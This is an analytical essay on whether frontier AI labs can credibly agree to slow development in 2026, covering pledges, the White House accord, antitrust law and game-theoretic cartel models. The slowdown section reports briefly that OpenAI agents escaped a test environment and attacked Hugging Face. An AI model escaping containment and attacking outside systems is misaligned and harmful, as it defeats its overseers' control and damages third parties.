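The labs also differ in how they fund their work. Google, Meta and SpaceX can fund AI from their older businesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI rely on investors and sales of AI. Investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of stock market trading, and at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

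### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged in it to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped the pledge, and Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic decides for itself what counts as significant. If Amodei is right that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, it will seldom have such a lead.

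Another promise depends on whether rivals also hold back, rather than on how far behind they are. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a market-leading lab as expecting to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier do the same "in a verifiable manner". A lab that made both promises would pause alone if it were far ahead, and otherwise only if its rivals paused too.

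Many people inside the labs accept that their companies need such conditions. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, but did not promise to slow down themselves.

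### Slowing down alone

Some labs have slowed down anyway. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on the next Astra model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight.

Amodei cited the attack in his September essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He proposed three steps:

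1. Each lab gives independent evaluators, such as the research group METR, permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Only the second step calls for companies to agree on restraint, and Amodei wrote that parts of it are "legally challenging" and need government support.

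*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk's public reply was "Dario is right", which does not commit SpaceX to anything. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

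Anthropic went further on 30 November. Amodei announced that it had moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also made two other changes:

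- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.
- It barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to research future models for 14 days, except in safety work.

Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The report adds that Anthropic has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems and to move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with plans to move more than 100 others.

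Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but the cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate. The company had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares jumped on the news. Shareholders may have valued the caution or expected the delay to cost little. Sacks had argued in September that customers already punish unpredictable models, so trading some power for reliability was good business.

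### What six companies signed together

The labs' only joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. It is voluntary, covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

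Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement.

| Deadline | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from using digital or technical systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
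| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

None of these four milestones limits how capable a model can be or when a company can train it, so a company could meet them all while speeding up development. The accord is therefore an agreement on safety practices, and it would become a restraint agreement only if a failed audit stopped a training run.

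### Who checks, and what a breach costs

| Commitment | Type | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | Conditional on its lead | Anthropic | Reputation |
| Anthropic's delay, release pause and 14-day wait | Unilateral | Anthropic, with evaluators able to observe | Reputation |
| Evaluators at Anthropic, matched by OpenAI | Unilateral, then matched | The evaluators | Publication of their findings |
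| White House accord | Joint | Each company's own team, auditor and board | No legal penalty |
| Agreed limits on the pace of progress | Joint, proposed only | – | – |

None of these commitments gives one lab a legal claim against another. Shareholders could sue a listed company that misled them about its safety controls, but the lawsuit would protect the shareholders, not the rival that had slowed down.

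The evaluators are the strongest check, because they can see unreleased models and training methods. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments and could publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with them.

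Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Rivals that rely on the evaluators to learn whether Anthropic has slowed down would have reason to want a say in choosing them.

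Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. His second essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and rules on the overall pace. The speed limit would lengthen Anthropic's 14-day wait to 60–90 days and apply it to every frontier company. The rules on pace would let a regulator block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He gives no values for these thresholds. Such a law would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the state would impose the restraint instead of competitors agreeing to it.

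### The request for legal cover

Under the Sherman Act, American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, regardless of their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research ventures, would give the labs only partial protection.

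Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which labs could use to compare what their models did in tests. By early October, AI companies had also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Labs could use that exemption to agree on when to train their next models.

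The best argument for some protection is that legal risk can deter even cooperation that a court would eventually allow. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) made this argument before the current dispute, mainly about joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources. Another Lawfare article suggests that Congress could protect safety work as it already protects the sharing of cybersecurity information, or that the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

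*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX under the Sherman Act. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, citing public statements such as Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The claim looks weak, because American courts do not treat similar behaviour by rivals as proof of an agreement. But only a law could prevent private suits like this one, since a promise by the agencies not to prosecute does not stop consumers from suing.

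### Moats and cartels

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that the labs want protection from competition. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, he told an audience in Washington, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He argued that regulation would create barriers to entry, and that adding an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

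Amodei's proposals partly answer this objection. The law he wants would apply only to frontier companies, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that obeying it should not shield a company from liability for harm. But the rules would apply to a newcomer just as it began to threaten the leaders, so exempting small companies would not remove the barrier entirely.

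Sacks accused the labs of seeking to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI need nobody's permission to slow down, because they are so far ahead that the frontier moves only as fast as they do. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he prefers product liability to an approval regime as a way to discipline the labs. He is right that antitrust law lets any company slow down by itself, and Anthropic has since done so. But his argument works only if the two labs are well ahead of everyone else and each trusts the other to slow down too. If Google is level with them, it could take the lead if they slowed down.

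### Safety talks and pace agreements

Several current and former officials reject the need for an exemption on different grounds, arguing that the law already allows companies to cooperate on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any lab that had a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate safety collaboration. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, considered existing laws sufficient to deal with dangerous products. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, agreed that the law allows at least talks, and said that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

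These statements don't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development. The officials' main precedent is a 2014 policy statement in which the two antitrust agencies said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq points out that this covers information such as the signatures of an attack, and does not necessarily extend to the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Labs could therefore probably tell each other about a dangerous behaviour they had found, but would take a much greater risk by agreeing to delay their next models until they had fixed it. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking a panel of contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such an agreement needs special protection.

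The labs could find out at little expense whether the Justice Department would challenge a proposed collaboration, because the department reviews such proposals in advance. It was reportedly considering new guidance as well. A lab that submitted a specific agreement, with its terms and end date, would learn more than one that asked for a general waiver.

### The carmakers who agreed not to do better

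The closest precedent for a cartel that slowed technology is the collusion between Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel.

Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, which drivers have to refill. A larger tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but takes up space and adds weight. Between 2009 and 2014, the carmakers' engineers met regularly and agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would aim to clean better than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so. The Commission did not find that the carmakers had fixed prices or broken the emissions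 limits. It had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, and it reduced the fines by a fifth for that reason.

The carmakers agreed to hold back a feature that protected the public, whereas the labs would hold back capabilities that might endanger it. But the case shows that competitors can break the law by agreeing on how good their technology will be, even if they never discuss prices. Standard-setting bodies commonly set minimum standards that each company is free to exceed. The case suggests that the accord could go wrong if the six companies also assured one another that nobody would go beyond the minimum, as the carmakers did.

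The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were legal, such as a standard shape for the filler neck of the AdBlue tank. European law can exempt an agreement whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition, so labs could argue that a pause qualifies because it makes AI safer. They would have to make that argument to the Commission as well as to the American government, because they also sell their models in Europe and an American waiver would not bind the Commission.

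## What collusion research predicts for an agreement to slow AI development

An agreement among AI labs to slow development would have the same basic structure as a cartel. Each lab would give up gains it could make on its own, provided the others did the same.

| | Cartel | Restraint agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What members hold back | Price cuts or output | More capable models |
| Deviation | A secret discount | A secret training run |
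| Punishment | A price war | Every lab returns to full speed |
| Gain from holding back | Higher profit | Lower risk of disaster and lower costs, but perhaps lower profit |
| What ends the game | The market disappears | One lab wins the race, or a disaster stops it |

The comparison between cartels and AI labs is weakest on whether firms gain from holding back. Collusion researchers assume that firms want an agreement and study whether they can keep it, but it is not obvious that AI labs want one.

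### Whether a slowdown pays

Labs that slow down sell less capable models than they otherwise would. They also save money, because training is expensive and some of that spending only wins customers from other labs. If the savings exceeded the lost sales, a slowdown would be profitable even if AI were perfectly safe, and the officials who suspect a cartel would be right. Otherwise, labs will join only if they value the lower risk or a law requires them to.

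In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) calculate how large the risk has to be. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

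Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress adds 10% a year to its profit and its rival's progress takes away 4%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the interest rate is 10%. Profits then grow by 6% a year if both firms race and by 3% if both keep pace with safety. Pacing together therefore lowers growth by 3 percentage points, and it benefits the firms only if racing carries a risk of disaster above 3% a year. If the risk is between 3% and 5%, both firms racing and both firms pacing are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above 5%, a firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

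These thresholds rise with the growth that firms give up, so the risk must be larger to justify restraint in a fast-growing industry. They also reflect only the firms' own lost profits. A lab that cared about harm to others would accept a slowdown at a lower risk.

Some lab leaders say they want a joint slowdown. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements don't commit the labs to anything, and labs also disagree about the danger. A lab that thinks the risk is too low to justify slowing down has no reason to join, however well the agreement works. Cartel members, by contrast, rarely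 disagree about whether a higher price would help them, even when they disagree about the best price.

### How soon the others must find out

Suppose n equal labs share a market while they hold back. A lab that races in secret wins the whole market until the others find out, T years later. Then everyone races and nobody earns anything. This is the Bertrand model from the earlier sections, so restraint holds if the discount factor over those T years is at least 1 − 1/n.

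As before, the discount factor falls with the interest rate r and with the chance that the game ends, here because one lab wins the race. If this happens at a rate of h a year, the discount factor over T years is e^(−(r + h)T). Restraint therefore holds only if

T < ln(n/(n − 1))/(r + h).

| Labs | Longest detection time if r + h = 0.1 | If r + h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 years | 8 months |
| 3 | 4.1 years | 5 months |
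| 5 | 2.2 years | 3 months |
| 9 | 1.2 years | 6 weeks |

The middle column describes an ordinary market with an interest rate of 10% and no expected end. The last column could describe the same interest rate with h = 0.9, which means a 59% chance that the race is decided within a year. Nobody knows h, but the agreement depends heavily on it. Annual inspections would be frequent enough for nine labs in the ordinary market, but too slow even for two in the fast race.

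### A lead that renewed racing cannot erase

The table assumes that the cheat earns nothing once racing resumes. A shop that undercuts its rivals loses its advantage once they match its price, but a lab that secretly trains a better model still has the model after the others find out. Suppose the cheat keeps a share s of the market's value once everyone is racing again. The limit on the detection time becomes ln((1 − s)n/(n − 1))/(r + h). The next table gives this limit in months for r + h = 1.

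| Labs | Cheat keeps nothing | Cheat keeps 10% | Cheat keeps 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | Restraint impossible |

A party that would get as much after cheating as it does under the agreement loses nothing by cheating, even if the others find out at once. The largest firm in the section on unequal capacities was hard to punish for the same reason.

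*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a lasting lead of this kind. A firm that breaks the agreement develops at full speed until its rival sees the result, and the rival never catches up. In the example above, where safety advances at half speed, the firms can tolerate a delay of about four years before the rival sees the result if racing carries a 3.5% yearly risk of disaster. This delay rises to nine years at 4% and 18 years at 4.5%. If growth, interest and risk were all ten times as high, the delays would shrink to about 5, 11 and 22 months.

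The tolerable delay is longer when racing is more dangerous, because the danger also threatens the firm that cheats. A firm that undercuts a cartel faces no such danger. Restraint is therefore easier when racing is more likely to cause a disaster, and harder when some lab is more likely to win the race.

The danger of racing also affects whether the threat of punishment is believable. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries and asks whether the country that kept its word would restart development after catching the other cheating. In the numerical example, survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the technology is worth 4. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if one country races and 40% if both do.

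Restarting gives the honest country back an even chance of control, worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 after allowing for catastrophe. The country spends 0.6 more on development and loses 0.2 through the added risk to its survival, so restarting is worthwhile. If it valued survival at more than 3, restarting would no longer be worthwhile, and the cheat could race unopposed. The country that fears disaster most therefore has the strongest reason to sign the agreement but the least credible threat to restart. This matters most when the cheat fears disaster less than its victim does, because two equally fearful rivals would both hesitate to race.

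### More labs

Collusion theory predicts that each additional lab shortens the time within which cheating must be detected to keep the agreement stable, and gives every lab another rival to trust. Models of AI races are instead mostly about how dangerous the race is without an agreement.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their set-up, in which each team has some capability and chooses how much safety to keep. Safety makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down. If losing the race is as bad as a disaster and the teams know one another's capability, the second-best team would give up all its safety to win. To stay ahead, the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead. If the capabilities of n teams fall at random between 0 and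 1, the average lead is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams join. If losing were only half as bad, the leader could keep twice as much safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule for all labs, another month of delay would be justified if it reduced the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires a far larger reduction, because it counts only its own share of the hazard and could lose the prize by arriving late.

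| Labs | Disaster risk, Armstrong and colleagues' model (calculated) | Hazard reduction a racing lab requires per month of delay, Gan | Catastrophe risk, Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 5.0 points | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 8.3 points | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.6 points | 81% |
| 5 | 83% | 12.5 points | 81% |

Gan took the 75% for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the table to it, so the table's levels are not forecasts. If the figure for three labs is 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Risk stops rising after four labs because the labs already put 95% of their computing power into research, the most Gan's model allows. The table also assumes that the total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab brings its own hazard, labs may slow down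 as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in Gan's examples with up to five labs.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for firms that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. They also find a critical number of firms above which all of them keep racing, even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

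Inspection can limit how much additional teams weaken an agreement. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share the income from AI products in proportion to their speed, and a team that skips safety earns nothing if it is caught. If skipping safety doubles a team's speed, it stops being profitable once the chance of being caught reaches 25% with two teams, 33% with three and 40% with five (calculated from that income alone). This threshold never exceeds 50%, however many teams there are.

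*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each choose when to stop for good and see at once when the other stops. At some level of capability, even a firm whose rival has stopped would prefer to stop too, because the added risk outweighs the added profit. A firm can therefore stop there knowing that its rival will follow. Fudenberg and Koh argue that the same reasoning works for any number of firms. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, however, endless racing can also be an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. The prediction for AI labs is that their number matters mostly when they cannot see what the others are doing, as in Stigler's account of secret discounts.

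### Leaders and laggards

An agreement that freezes every lab at its current position favours the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a follower that each choose between racing and a moratorium. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing lowers safety to 0.85, taken in the next table as an 85% chance of avoiding disaster. The last column gives the largest W at which a player would keep to the moratorium even if being the only one to race guaranteed victory and went unpunished.

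| Player | Chance of winning if both hold back | Largest W at which it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | 80% | 0.75 |
| Equal rival | 50% | 0.30 |
| Laggard | 20% | 0.19 |

A company that is behind in AI is the most likely to break the agreement. Like a maverick firm with few sales and a lot of spare capacity, it gains little from the agreement and could grow a great deal by breaking it. A large company with plenty of computing power and few AI customers would be in this position.

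A cartel can keep a member that would otherwise leave by giving it a larger quota. Similarly, labs could let the laggard catch up first, as in the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader slows down or waits. After that, both keep pace with safety. The leader agrees to this only if capability is not too far ahead of safety. Otherwise it prefers to keep racing and protect its lead.

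Labs could also share the gains from winning the race. In Gan's race model, cutting the prize from 50% to 25% of the labs' total value lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The lysine cartel's compensation rule similarly reduced the gain from outselling rivals.

Although similar firms usually collude more easily, a pause may be harder to police when labs are similar. In Gan's pause model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The leader then has less time to react, so deterring a secret advance takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

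Other race models also suggest that rivals behave more cautiously when they are far apart. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a weak laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn that they are far apart. Revealing capabilities can therefore reduce the danger when the gap is large, but can increase it when the gap is small.

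These results are consistent if we treat the need for an agreement separately from the ability to keep it. A lab far ahead can slow down alone. Labs that are almost level have more reason to agree and can punish one another more effectively, but they have the least time to notice a breach. The leading American labs are almost level, since Amodei puts them a few months apart.

### Labs that stay outside

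A lab outside an agreement to slow AI development would benefit from the members' restraint while taking their customers, as a firm outside a cartel does. The harm it causes depends on how close it is to the frontier, because an outsider that reaches the frontier can bring back the danger that the members gave up profit to avoid.

In Gan's race model of three leading labs, one lab slowing down alone achieves 27% of the reduction in catastrophe risk that a common rule would. If that lab cuts its research to the level the rule would set, its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas it would fall to 6% if the rule bound all three labs.

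Whether rivals match a small slowdown by one lab depends on how many labs there are. In this model, each lab has a stake that it keeps if it survives, and the winner also gets the prize. When one of n labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is more than n(n − 2) times a single lab's stake, and speed up if it is less. With two labs, this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The prize must be worth more than three stakes if there are three labs, eight if there are four, and 15 if there are five. Leading by example is therefore plausible with two labs but doubtful with five.

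Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic about leading by example. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety leads its competitors to slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be hard to reverse, which Anthropic's experimental delay is not. A promise that takes effect only if every leading lab signs would address the incentive to stay out, because a lab that refused would face a full race instead of a group of restrained rivals, as in Selten's model with such a commitment added. Labs would still have to agree on which of them count as leading.

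### Followers that slow when the leaders do

An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that Chinese labs would slow down if American labs did, because they save effort by following the American labs. They train on the answers of American models (distillation), copy proven methods and buy datasets after the price has fallen. Cartel research might suggest the opposite, that a slowdown would let weaker labs catch up, because high cartel prices attract new firms.

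The article cites an estimate that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, this advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The actual lead is about seven months, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation gains the Chinese labs about 6.5 months. If American labs delayed new models by an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models would have this effect. According to the article, a limit on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

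Gan supports the argument with a model of two countries. The follower progresses through its own research and by absorbing a fixed share of its gap with the leader each month. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less and less to absorb. If the leader keeps moving at about an eighth of full speed, its lead shrinks but it is never overtaken. Gan assumes that the follower would take 12 months to close a six-month lead if the leader stopped, and calculates from this that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. With an eight-month lead and the same catch-up time, a simpler version of the calculation gives 58%.

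The argument would be weaker if distillers collected less data or if a pause lasted a long time. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, the followers will progress more slowly but depend more on their own research, so a slowdown by the leaders will hold them back less. ChinaTalk doubts it will last, partly because a model that writes code on the customer's machine has to reveal the steps it takes. Computing power would keep growing during a pause, and in Gan's model the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. With the example's monitoring costs, the two countries can sustain the pause for about 19 months.

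New developers would weaken a long pause much as entry weakens a cartel that admits every newcomer, even if none of them passed the leaders. As computing gets cheaper, more companies could afford to train a model at the level where the leaders stopped. If the number of labs at that level rose from two to five, the tolerable detection time in the fast race above would fall from eight months to three.

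Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answers the objection about China by saying that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take precautions. In Gan's model, too, restricting the follower's own research, or what it absorbs from the leader, lengthens its catch-up time. Limiting what followers absorb conflicts with another remedy, having labs publish every finding immediately. In Gan's race model, this would slow labs to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none could get ahead of the others, but followers would get the findings too.

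### Open talks and hidden training

Unlike cartels, AI labs can negotiate in public, at least about safety. In experiments, talking raised the price that even eight firms could sustain. In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium is an endless race, but when it is intermediate, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. Public statements may help firms stop. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

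Labs can also let inspectors in, whereas a cartel has to hide its records. Inspectors who see unreleased models can find a breach sooner, and they don't have to catch every breach to deter cheating. In Gan's example of two countries, a 32% chance of discovery within 12 months is enough to deter a secret advance, because a country would gain little by cheating compared with what it would lose if discovered. But a country that cheated anyway would still go undiscovered 68% of the time, which may be too often if one success is irreversible. Faster detection can also backfire by tempting each firm to wait until the other has stopped, as in *Racing to Ruin*.

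The largest advantage is that a government could enforce the agreement. Fining a lab that cheated would avoid punishing everyone with a more dangerous race, and a law that bound all labs would settle who takes part. The law would have to limit speed, though, because labs in Gan's race model respond to safer methods by racing faster. Making the White House accord binding would therefore not be enough in that model. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, labs would raise the share they spend on research from 50% to 75%. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited research.

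Other differences make an agreement to slow down harder to sustain than collusion on price. Customers see prices, and a firm that loses sales knows that something has changed. A lab can train a model for months without selling anything, so its rivals get no warning from lost sales. Speed is also harder to define than price. In experiments, people cooperated far less when they could choose any degree of cooperation than when they had only two options, which suggests that a ban on training runs above a certain size would work better than a promise to slow down.

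Finally, collusion relies on many future rounds, and an AI race may offer few. A petrol station can test a rival's intentions every day, but a lab decides on a major training run perhaps a few times a year, and one of those runs could settle the race. In theory, collusion should fail from the start if firms know which round is the last. A pause with a fixed end date is less fragile than this if only a long lead is decisive, because a lab that cheats shortly before the end gains only a short head start.
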